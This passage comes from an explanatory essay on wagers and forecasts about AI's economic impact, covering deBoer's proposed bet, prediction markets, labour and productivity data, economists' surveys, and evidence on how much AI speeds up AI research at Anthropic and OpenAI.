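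The result depends heavily on how finely jobs are categorised. Suppose each category independently has a 0.2% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, for any reason. With 23 categories, the chance that at least one does so is about 4.5%. With 867, the number of detailed occupations, it is about 82%, and deBoer would probably lose because of a small, obscure occupation.

Under the broad reading, deBoer is fairly safe. A trader on Manifold pointed out that the largest change the Bureau projects for any major group between 2024 and 2034 is a 12.4% rise in healthcare support. The trader admitted that such projections can miss badly. In 2014 the Bureau expected healthcare support to grow by 23% over ten years, and it grew by 88%. Even so, it would be extraordinary for a major group to lose half its jobs in three years.

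Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include this condition. The LessWrong user zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one in *zeshen's shortform*. DeBoer could fix it by specifying the major groups or setting a minimum size.

### The chance that all 17 hold

DeBoer loses if even one condition fails, which makes his position weaker than any single line of the table suggests. Take the five conditions that traders thought least likely to hold. They are the ones on occupational categories (71%), productivity (78%), combined employment in the five professions (85%), the top 1%'s share of income (85%) and GDP (86%). If they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be

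0.71 × 0.78 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.86 = 34%

Multiplying all 17 prices gives about 8%. But a separate Manifold market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, gave him a 60% chance of winning on his original terms (61% in a slightly later copy of the page).

The two markets can be consistent because the conditions aren't independent. If AI replaced half of all consultants and accountants, unemployment would rise, professional services would shrink and a few companies might take a much larger share of profits. A severe depression would also break several conditions together. If every scenario that broke any condition also broke the one on occupations, deBoer's chance of winning would equal the 71% chance that the occupations condition holds. It can't be higher than that, so 60% is close to the maximum.

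Adding up each condition's chance of failing gives an average of 2.3 failures, whether or not the failures are connected. If deBoer has a 40% chance of losing, all of those failures must fall within that 40%, so an average of 2.3 ÷ 0.4, or nearly six, conditions fail when he loses. Taken literally, the prices imply that the economy will probably stay normal, but that if it doesn't, it will change in many ways at once.

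These figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because the traders use play money, there aren't many of them, and the prices come from different dates. Long-dated markets also tend to overprice unlikely events, because few people want to tie up their funds for three years to earn a few percent. For example, traders gave an 8% chance that the Gini coefficient would reach 0.60 by early 2029, although the Census Bureau's figure has been below 0.50. If the individual failures are overpriced, the average of six is too high as well.

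Several traders thought 60% was far too low for deBoer's chance of winning. One of them, a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6, put it at 85–90% and called his conditions "absurdly wide". Another trader found it interesting that AI models so consistently predict that AI won't change life much.

### A great deal can change without deBoer losing

The bot's complaint is fair. The US labour force is about 170.5 million people, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), and 6.9 million of them are unemployed. At 18% unemployment, that figure would be almost 31 million, so deBoer could still win his $5,000 if about 24 million more people became unemployed. He would also win if the economy grew by a third in three years, a yearly rate almost three times what the Forecasting Research Institute's economists expected even with AI that outperforms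 top humans.

One trader called the wager self-defeating because deBoer would win if growth stayed just inside his limits, even though growth that fast would be unmatched in the United States since the Second World War and would support Alexander's view of AI. DeBoer could also lose if one small occupation collapsed in an otherwise unchanged economy.

DeBoer has responded to the criticism that his limits are too generous. In the interview he said that 18% unemployment "is not an extravagant figure" for people who really believe that AI is about to destroy huge numbers of jobs. He evidently also commented under Kling's essay that a pandemic had pushed unemployment to 15% only about five years earlier. He found it difficult to set limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't break.

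Wide limits don't remove that difficulty, because a war over Taiwan or a worse pandemic could still break some of them. The bettors could agree to ignore any disaster that AI didn't mostly cause, but then somebody would have to decide what had caused it. DeBoer chose economic statistics to avoid that sort of argument.

Three years may also be too short. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, leaving aside the trouble with occupations, but expected many or all of his limits to be breached within six or eight years. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He gives even odds that AI will make a comparable transition in under ten. AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department that installs it, though regulation could slow it a lot.

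For some of the conditions, the effective window is shorter than three years. The Census Bureau normally publishes a year's income figures the following September, so the newest Gini coefficient available in February 2029 will describe 2027. Occupational figures also come out with a long delay. If AI transformed work in the second half of 2028, some of deBoer's conditions would be judged as met because the figures showing the change had not yet been published.

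A win for deBoer would therefore do very little to change the minds of people who agree with Alexander. Suppose deBoer has a 98% chance of winning if he is right about AI and a 90% chance if Alexander is right. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in deBoer's view only from 50% to 52% if he wins. If he loses, they should raise their confidence in Alexander's view to 83%, and further if AI was plainly the cause. A deBoer win would be much worse for Suleyman than for Alexander, because Suleyman's forecast ran out in 2027.

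But deBoer's doubts extend well beyond 2029, and he bases them on history. When he was at school in 1998, a distinguished geneticist assured his class that the human genome project would put doctors out of work within a decade. He says the internet and the smartphone changed everyday life profoundly, yet American productivity now grows at nearly the same rate as in the mid-1990s. That comparison leaves out a boom in between. Productivity grew by close to 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and many economists attribute much of the boom to computers. It later faded, which supports deBoer's view that things regress to the mean. While it lasted, it showed up in the statistics, but it was far too small to break any of his limits.

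### Looking for AI in the 2026 statistics

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in *Import AI 459* (2026) that the vast majority of economic data show nothing especially unusual. He says that he and everyone else working in AI find it impossible to reconcile this with what the technology can do and how people are using it. He compares AI to a shark under the surface that most economists haven't noticed, and recommends *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper co-written by the economist Anton Korinek. Clark has an obvious interest in AI having large economic effects, which makes his concession about the data more credible.

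AI could well be doing more than GDP measures. GDP counts what people pay for, so if AI makes legal advice almost free, the client is better off but measured output may fall. Imported chips don't add to GDP either, however much an American company spends on them. A flat statistic therefore doesn't prove that nothing has happened, but Clark's side can't yet point to the effect that GDP may be missing.

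Productivity is the most promising place to look for AI's effects. The Tribune reports that in the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose by 0.1%. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect both changes if AI were replacing labour.

But other causes could produce the same numbers. The faster growth in productivity dates from a business cycle that began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Retirements and the crackdown on immigration have also left fewer people competing for jobs, Hindustan Times reports, and employers who can't find staff have to get more out of those they have. Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate a lot too. Over the whole year the gain was 2.1%, slightly below the recent average.

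It is even harder to blame AI for the job figures. In 2025 American employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month, the weakest hiring outside a recession since 2002. The slump could be mistaken for AI layoffs, but Hindustan Times attributes it to uncertainty over trade policy, and Richter adds that the federal government has shed 328,000 jobs since January 2025. In 2026 AI models became far more capable, yet hiring recovered to an average of about 86,000 jobs a month through October, before slight downward revisions. If AI had been the main cause of the slump, hiring should have been even weaker in 2026.

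Part of the recovery comes from AI. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Factories and construction firms have together added almost 200,000 jobs in 2026 after cutting 117,000 in 2025, and data centres are one reason. So far, AI's clearest effect on American employment may be the construction and factory jobs it has created. Total employment doesn't show these gains separately from any jobs that AI has removed elsewhere, so the two partly cancel out.

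A falling participation rate can also mislead. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) found that the drop in the first half of 2026 came mostly from a statistical correction and an ageing population, though participation among people of prime working age fell sharply too. Richter reports that by October the prime-age rate was back in its highest range for over 24 years. IBTimes UK points out that monthly figures can show people leaving the labour force but not why.

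### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns a group of workers too small to noticeably change the national totals. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used payroll records for millions of American workers from ADP, a company that processes pay for employers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, divided workers by age, and tracked each group's employment from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

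Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to young workers in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work rather than to help them do it. The economists' August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap at 19%.

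The 19% gap compares employment in the exposed group with employment among its peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if the exposed group's employment had stayed flat while its peers' grew by 23%. Much of the adjustment can happen without sackings, because a company can stop replacing its juniors as they gain experience and move up.

The economists compare workers within the same company at the same time, so a firm that cut staff across the board because of high interest rates or a lost contract wouldn't produce the gap. But the comparison can't rule out other causes that hit junior desk jobs in particular, at many companies, at about the same time.

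Remote work is a plausible explanation for the fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. The most exposed jobs are done at a computer, and most can be done from home. New employees learn a lot by sitting near experienced ones, so a company whose staff work from home may decide that beginners aren't worth training. It may also find that a job that can be done from home can be done more cheaply from another country. Either decision would reduce the hiring of young people while sparing their older colleagues. The 2025 study tested this by excluding jobs that could be done remotely, and the pattern remained. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because such classifications are rough and the remaining jobs may differ in other ways.

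Payroll records can therefore establish the gap much more firmly than its cause. To show that AI caused it, an economist has to estimate how many young programmers the same companies would have employed if ChatGPT had never existed, which nobody can observe. Employers' own accounts don't help much because, as deBoer points out, a company has every incentive to blame AI for job cuts that are really due to bloat or poor planning. A manager might also freeze junior hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, so jobs could disappear before AI is able to do them.

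The timing of adoption would be better evidence. If companies that bought AI tools early stopped hiring juniors soon afterwards, while similar companies with the same remote-working rules kept hiring them until they bought the tools too, remote work would be a poor explanation. Another useful test would be whether the number of young workers is falling in jobs that are exposed to AI but have to be done on site.

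Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would barely affect the measures that decide deBoer's bet. His measure of participation starts at age 25, so it misses most of the people in the study. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of a profession and their employment drops by 19%, the profession shrinks by 1.5%. DeBoer doesn't lose until his five professions together have shrunk by more than 45%. He could therefore be on course to win easily even while a 23-year-old programmer who can't find a first job has good reason to think that something has changed.

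## Longer wagers on economic growth

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky have bet on whether AI will disrupt the world economy within twenty years, while deBoer's proposed wager covers the American economy over three. Karnofsky suspects AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan, who is likely to lose his exam bet, doubts that anything dramatic will happen soon.

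Under the terms Caplan published, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%.

The bet pays out on either a boom or a collapse because Karnofsky is more confident about the size of the change than its direction. If he gave each outcome a 10% chance, he would lose money on average by betting on just one at the bet's odds, but a bet on both would have a 20% chance of winning. Caplan can accept a bet that covers both because he thinks both are unlikely.

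Both limits are a long way from normal experience. To quadruple in 20 years, output would have to grow by

4^(1/20) − 1 = 7.2% a year

At 3% annual growth, close to the recent average, world output would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Caplan would win even if it tripled. One reader thought it would be incredibly funny if AI raised it to 3.99 times. That would resemble Caplan's earlier bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, which he won because Britain left a month after the deadline. As for declines, even the pandemic cut world output by only about 3% in 2020. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

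Slow growth in the early years wouldn't decide the bet. If output grew by 3% a year until 2040, it could still quadruple by the deadline, but it would have to grow by about 26% a year from then on. The terms also don't require AI to be the cause. Karnofsky would win if a nuclear war halved world output, and Caplan could lose without changing his mind about AI.

Karnofsky trusts Caplan, his opponent, to judge the bet. Caplan will decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed a limit, whatever the official figures are, and he has promised to count production that statisticians might miss. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build huge quantities of things for their own purposes, perhaps in space, without selling any of them to people. Once the result is clear, the loser has three months to pay and concede publicly. If either man dies first, no one has to pay, but a backup judge will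 still name a winner.

### Fifteen per cent in a year

On 14 August 2026, Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, posted on X to propose a bet with a nearer deadline. Five people had agreed on terms within two days, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on Moll's website, sets them out. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per head is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier.

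| Expects fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds the fast-growth side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. If he wins, Moll's money will go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the bettors are relying on each other's reputations.

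American output per head has grown this fast only during the Second World War, in official figures that go back to 1929. These terms don't require AI to be the cause either, so another mobilisation on that scale could decide the bet.

A recovery from a slump won't decide the wager. Suppose output per head falls from 100 to 90, then recovers to 99 a year later. That is 10% growth, but output is still 1% below its previous peak. After a worse slump, from 100 to 80, a recovery to 95 in a year would be growth of almost 19%, enough to win under a simpler rule that counted only yearly growth. Under the agreed rule, the fast-growth side would need output per head to reach 115, which is 15% above the previous peak.

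Moll posted that clause, which protects him from paying out on a rebound. MacAskill posted one that protects his own side by counting only human beings in the population. If 100 people produce 100 units of output and AI raises this to 200, output per head doubles. But if statisticians also counted 100 AI systems as inhabitants, output per head would appear unchanged, and MacAskill would lose even though the growth he predicted had happened.

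The bettors also planned for revisions. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later changes to the data won't reopen the bet. They need a judge less than Caplan and Karnofsky do, but they are also bound by official GDP. If AI produced a great deal that the statisticians left out, MacAskill couldn't appeal to a judge unless the official figures themselves became ambiguous.

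### Brynjolfsson is ahead of Gordon

The economists Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson made a bet with a much lower threshold. They met in San Diego in 2020 and staked $400, to go to charity, according to Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*. Brynjolfsson, whose later study of young workers found the hiring gap in exposed jobs, wins if American productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Productivity here means output per hour in private non-farm businesses.

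Gordon thinks that the slow growth of recent decades is not temporary. He argues in *The coming productivity growth* (2021) that there was little growth anywhere before 1800 and might be little in future. Productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed it to grow more than 60% faster to win the bet. He expected AI to raise growth that much because it affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery.

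Brynjolfsson is winning so far. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, The Tribune reported in November 2026. For the ten-year average to fall to 1.8%, productivity would have to grow by less than about 1% a year from now until the end of 2029. In August 2026, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning, which looks low.

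Revisions could still narrow Brynjolfsson's lead. The Labor Department first put growth in 2024 at 2.7%, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and now puts it at 3.2%. Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7% for 2025, but Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports that the official figure is now 2.3%. Figures for the 2010s also vary, with Gordon using 1.1% and Syverson (2026) giving about 1.5%. That difference is as large as the gap between Brynjolfsson's 2.2% and the 1.8% he needs.

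The revised figures also make it harder to credit recent AI models with the improvement. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so growth slowed while the models got much better. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

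Some people on Brynjolfsson's side say much the same. His co-author Daniel Rock thinks that the AI now showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI will show up later, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, written by a friend and business partner of both men. Brynjolfsson could therefore win his bet even if chatbots had contributed almost nothing by 2029.

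If he does, Gordon will have been wrong to predict that slow growth would continue, but he won't have to concede anything about chatbots. He isn't very sceptical about their effect on jobs anyway. He told the reporter that AI will transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar occupations within five years. He pointed out that Excel wiped out bookkeeping jobs before it created better-paid ones for financial analysts.

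### A break that economists blame on AI

In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander gave a 15% chance that AI would cause a visible bump or dip in some big economic indicator by 1 January 2028. He expected AI to be dazzling long before it changed the statistics. He headed the passage "Solow's Law", after the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity figures.

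Alexander later asked traders on Manifold a version of the question, *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*, covering GDP, GDP per head, unemployment and productivity. To count, the break must be clearly larger than ordinary year-to-year variation, and most economists must attribute it directly to AI. He will decide the outcome from his impression of economists' views.

He has settled two awkward cases in advance. A downturn caused by an AI bubble bursting won't count, because it would be an effect of the AI industry rather than AI itself. If economists attribute only part of a break to AI, it counts if that part would have been visible by itself. For example, a four-percentage-point jump in growth would count if economists credited AI with three of those points, but not if they credited it with a quarter of a point.

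By September 2025 traders had bought at prices of around 40%, far above Alexander's original 15%. One of them argued that this was probably too high, because the break would have to begin by about the middle of 2027 to allow for late statistics and slow agreement among economists. Another doubted that any single technology had caused a visible break since the industrial revolution.

No such break had appeared by the autumn of 2026. But the Manifold question leaves out inflation, which was one of the examples in Alexander's 2023 forecast. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up memory chip prices, that software prices have also risen, and that the two increases together have raised headline inflation. This can hardly be called a visible bump, but it is closer to one than anything in the productivity figures.

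### Is growth late or not coming?

Someone who expected faster growth can always say that it is late, and sometimes that is true. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered whether hopes for AI were false, and argued that delay was the likelier explanation for weak productivity. A sceptic needs to know what evidence would count against delay as an explanation.

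Slow adoption is the simplest cause of delay. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American companies and found that AI use was already widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. If shallow use is the problem, output per hour should rise faster at the firms that use AI most heavily than at similar firms that use it lightly, and the gap should widen as the heavy users learn. If most firms come to use AI for a large part of their work and still produce no more per hour, sceptics will be right that AI has little economic effect.

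AI can also speed up most of a job and leave the rest as a bottleneck. If it does a share *s* of the work instantly, and the same people do the remainder at their old speed, output can rise at most to

1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level

Automating half the work doubles output, and automating three quarters quadruples it, if the people whose tasks disappear can help with what is left. If they can't, the gain is smaller. A drug company might design molecules in a day and still wait years for clinical trials. If trials are holding the company back, we would expect a growing queue of promising molecules and higher pay for people who can run trials. If there is no queue, or the molecules in it turn out to be useless, the problem lies elsewhere.

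GDP may also be missing AI's free benefits. Government statisticians can't simply look up the paid benefits either, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* explains. Its baseline model finds that AI raises productivity, but the results become less robust under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive. Surveys could test for the free benefits by offering people money to give up AI for a month. If users demanded large and rising sums rather than a few dollars, GDP would be missing something valuable. The free benefits can't help MacAskill win his bet unless they turn into measured growth, which may never happen.

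The last explanation is that investment comes before output. Suppose a firm of 100 people asks ten of them to redesign how it works around AI. For a year it sells a tenth less while its staff work the same hours, so its measured productivity falls. If the new system works, productivity rises above its starting level. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern a J-curve. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the United States was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase".

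The Decoder answered that the growth Brynjolfsson cited could come from building data centres and not from using AI, and noted that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt it. Investment can raise output per hour even if nobody has found a better way to do anything. If equipment earns a third of national income, giving workers 6% more of it per hour raises output per hour by about 2%. RAND, a research institute, therefore recommends looking at total factor productivity, which measures how much more the economy gets from the same labour and equipment. If Brynjolfsson is right, total factor productivity should rise and keep rising after the building boom slows. If growth in output per hour slows along with the building, investment probably caused most of the earlier growth.

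### What economists expect from very capable AI

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines guesses about what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. This is the survey whose economists, Schubert suspected, had not taken in the scenario.

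Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with an exceptional record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. Everyone considered three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
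- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and writes books of Pulitzer calibre.

The descriptions cover only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents had to judge for themselves how much laws, habits and the difficulty of reorganising would delay its use. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecast for yearly GDP growth in the United States.

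| | All things considered, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025, so the economists expect almost no change overall, and only a moderate boom if AI surpasses people at most tasks. They most often explained this by saying that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was for electricity, cars and personal computers. Many also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

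Schubert's suspicion is less plausible given how the survey worked. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it, and the researchers went back to anyone whose answers contradicted each other. But the survey displayed historical growth prominently, which Karger and colleagues admit may have kept forecasts too close to the past. The final sample also included just 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, so economists with strong views on AI may be over- or under-represented.

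The researchers then broke down the spread in the economists' GDP forecasts for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for most of it. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16%, and disagreement about AI progress just 0.3%. The difference is partly arithmetical. If rapid progress adds less than a percentage point to growth, giving it a 25% chance instead of 5% barely changes the GDP forecast. The scenarios also bundle software with robots, so two economists who pictured different machines would seem to disagree about the economy. Even so, a ratio of about 50 to 1 is hard to explain by vague wording alone.

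Economists can disagree this much while using the same equation. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks he expected AI to take over profitably within ten years, about 4.6%, by the cost it would save on them, about 14%, and got a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula and got between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year. By the mid-2030s, economists should be able to measure both of Acemoglu's inputs and see whether either was too low.

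### The forecasts against the bets

| | What has to happen | What the median economist expects if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson beats Gordon | Productivity grows by over 1.8% a year in the 2020s | 3.2% a year by 2030 |
| Alexander's question resolves yes | A break clearly larger than normal variation by 2028 | GDP growth 0.8 points higher than otherwise |
| MacAskill's side beats Moll's | Output per head rises 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033 | GDP growth of 3.3% a year to 2029 |
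| Karnofsky beats Caplan through a boom | World output grows by 7.2% a year for 20 years | American GDP growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s |

The economists expect productivity to grow by 2% a year even if AI progress is slow, so Brynjolfsson could win his bet at a threshold that barely distinguishes slow progress from fast. Alexander's question has the opposite problem, because AI could surpass people at most tasks without causing a noticeable break in growth by 2028. An extra 0.8 points of growth would be worth a great deal over a generation, but American growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

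If the survey is right, Karnofsky would probably lose too, barring a collapse. An economy growing at 3.5% a year takes 40 years to quadruple, and one growing at the 5.3% expected by the AI industry and policy group takes 27. Those forecasts are for the United States, and poorer countries can grow faster. But world output would have to grow at twice the economists' rate to reach Karnofsky's target in time.

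The disagreement is widest over Moll's bet. MacAskill needs at least a one-in-five chance of 15% growth within a year for the bet to be worth taking. Even assuming rapid progress, the AI industry and policy group, the most optimistic in the survey, put only a 10% chance on growth above 9.3% a year in the late 2040s. That forecast is a five-year average, which could hide a single year of much faster growth, and a few respondents expected growth well above 10%. But most of the economists surveyed should be eager to take Moll's side at these odds. If MacAskill wins because of AI, those economists will have to explain why their precedents from electricity and computers were such a poor guide.

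## Is AI speeding up AI research?

An AI company could see a great change coming in its own research much earlier than Moll and MacAskill, who have to wait for the national accounts. If AI helps researchers build better AI, and the better AI then helps them more, progress could speed up inside a handful of companies while GDP and unemployment still looked normal. A company that doubled its pace at the start of 2027 would make four years of progress at its old pace by the end of 2028, six weeks before deBoer's proposed bet would end.

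Both camps look to AI research for early evidence. Most of what happens in *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But CSET, the Georgetown think tank that hosted the two groups' workshop, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people start from different assumptions about how research works. News that AI writes code faster matters a great deal to someone who thinks progress is limited by how many experiments a team can run, but little to someone who thinks it is limited by good ideas.

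### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines going into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic thinks it is too low, because its tracking has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the other lines.

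Anthropic's earlier claims about this were less well supported. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, articles quoted him as saying that this had happened at Anthropic, which Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed. The prediction now looks late by most of a year, which is still fairly close for a forecast that many programmers found absurd.

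The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI makes code easier to write, so people write more of it, including tools they would once have done without. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer overseeing the job estimated that a person would have needed four years for it, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on it.

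In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

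"Leads" is a strong word for doing what a supervisor asks. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, the overall work would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast unless the rest sped up too. The rest has probably sped up, since Claude helps with most of it, but the index doesn't measure by how much. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is better evidence than the 26% itself, because a lenient rating scale would have inflated the February figure too.

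In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The figures behind the announcement mostly measure how much researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The agents' running time could be high because they are useful or because they are slow. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI admits that they had far more computing power to run them on.

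The most informative figure is that, over the previous six months, the agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what they produced. Calling them interns is fair, since human interns also need correcting, but agents that need help with most half-day tasks don't double a laboratory's output.

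### How much faster do people work?

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra tools and clean-up jobs. It finds the answer plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

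There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in its own experiments that programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

In the first of those experiments, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

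This became the sceptics' favourite study, but the tools soon improved. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and discussed the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers returning from the first trial were now about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and new recruits were about 1.04 times as fast. Both estimates were imprecise enough to be consistent with no speed-up.

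METR thinks its measurements of AI uplift are too low because of which programmers took part and which tasks they included. Programmers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. Some who did join held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. With AI, all ten take 7.5 hours, an uplift of 1.33x. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the study, METR will measure an uplift of 1x, meaning no speedup.

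So the trial underestimates the uplift and the polls probably overestimate it. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who forecasts when AI will replace programmers partly from coding uplift, put that uplift at about 2x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. These are informed guesses, and nobody has repeated the randomised trial with the models that Anthropic's staff now use. Repeating it may no longer be possible, since few people would agree to work without them.

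Self-reported productivity gains have kept rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR collected these answers from informal polls on Slack and treated them as very weak evidence. But even if employees overestimate their productivity, the increase is real as long as they always overestimate it by the same factor.

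### Doing experiments and choosing them

AI is now very good at experiments with a fixed goal. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52x result doesn't mean real training would become 52 times faster.

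In a less tidy project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The most important limitation is that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, since researchers want methods that work outside the experiment.

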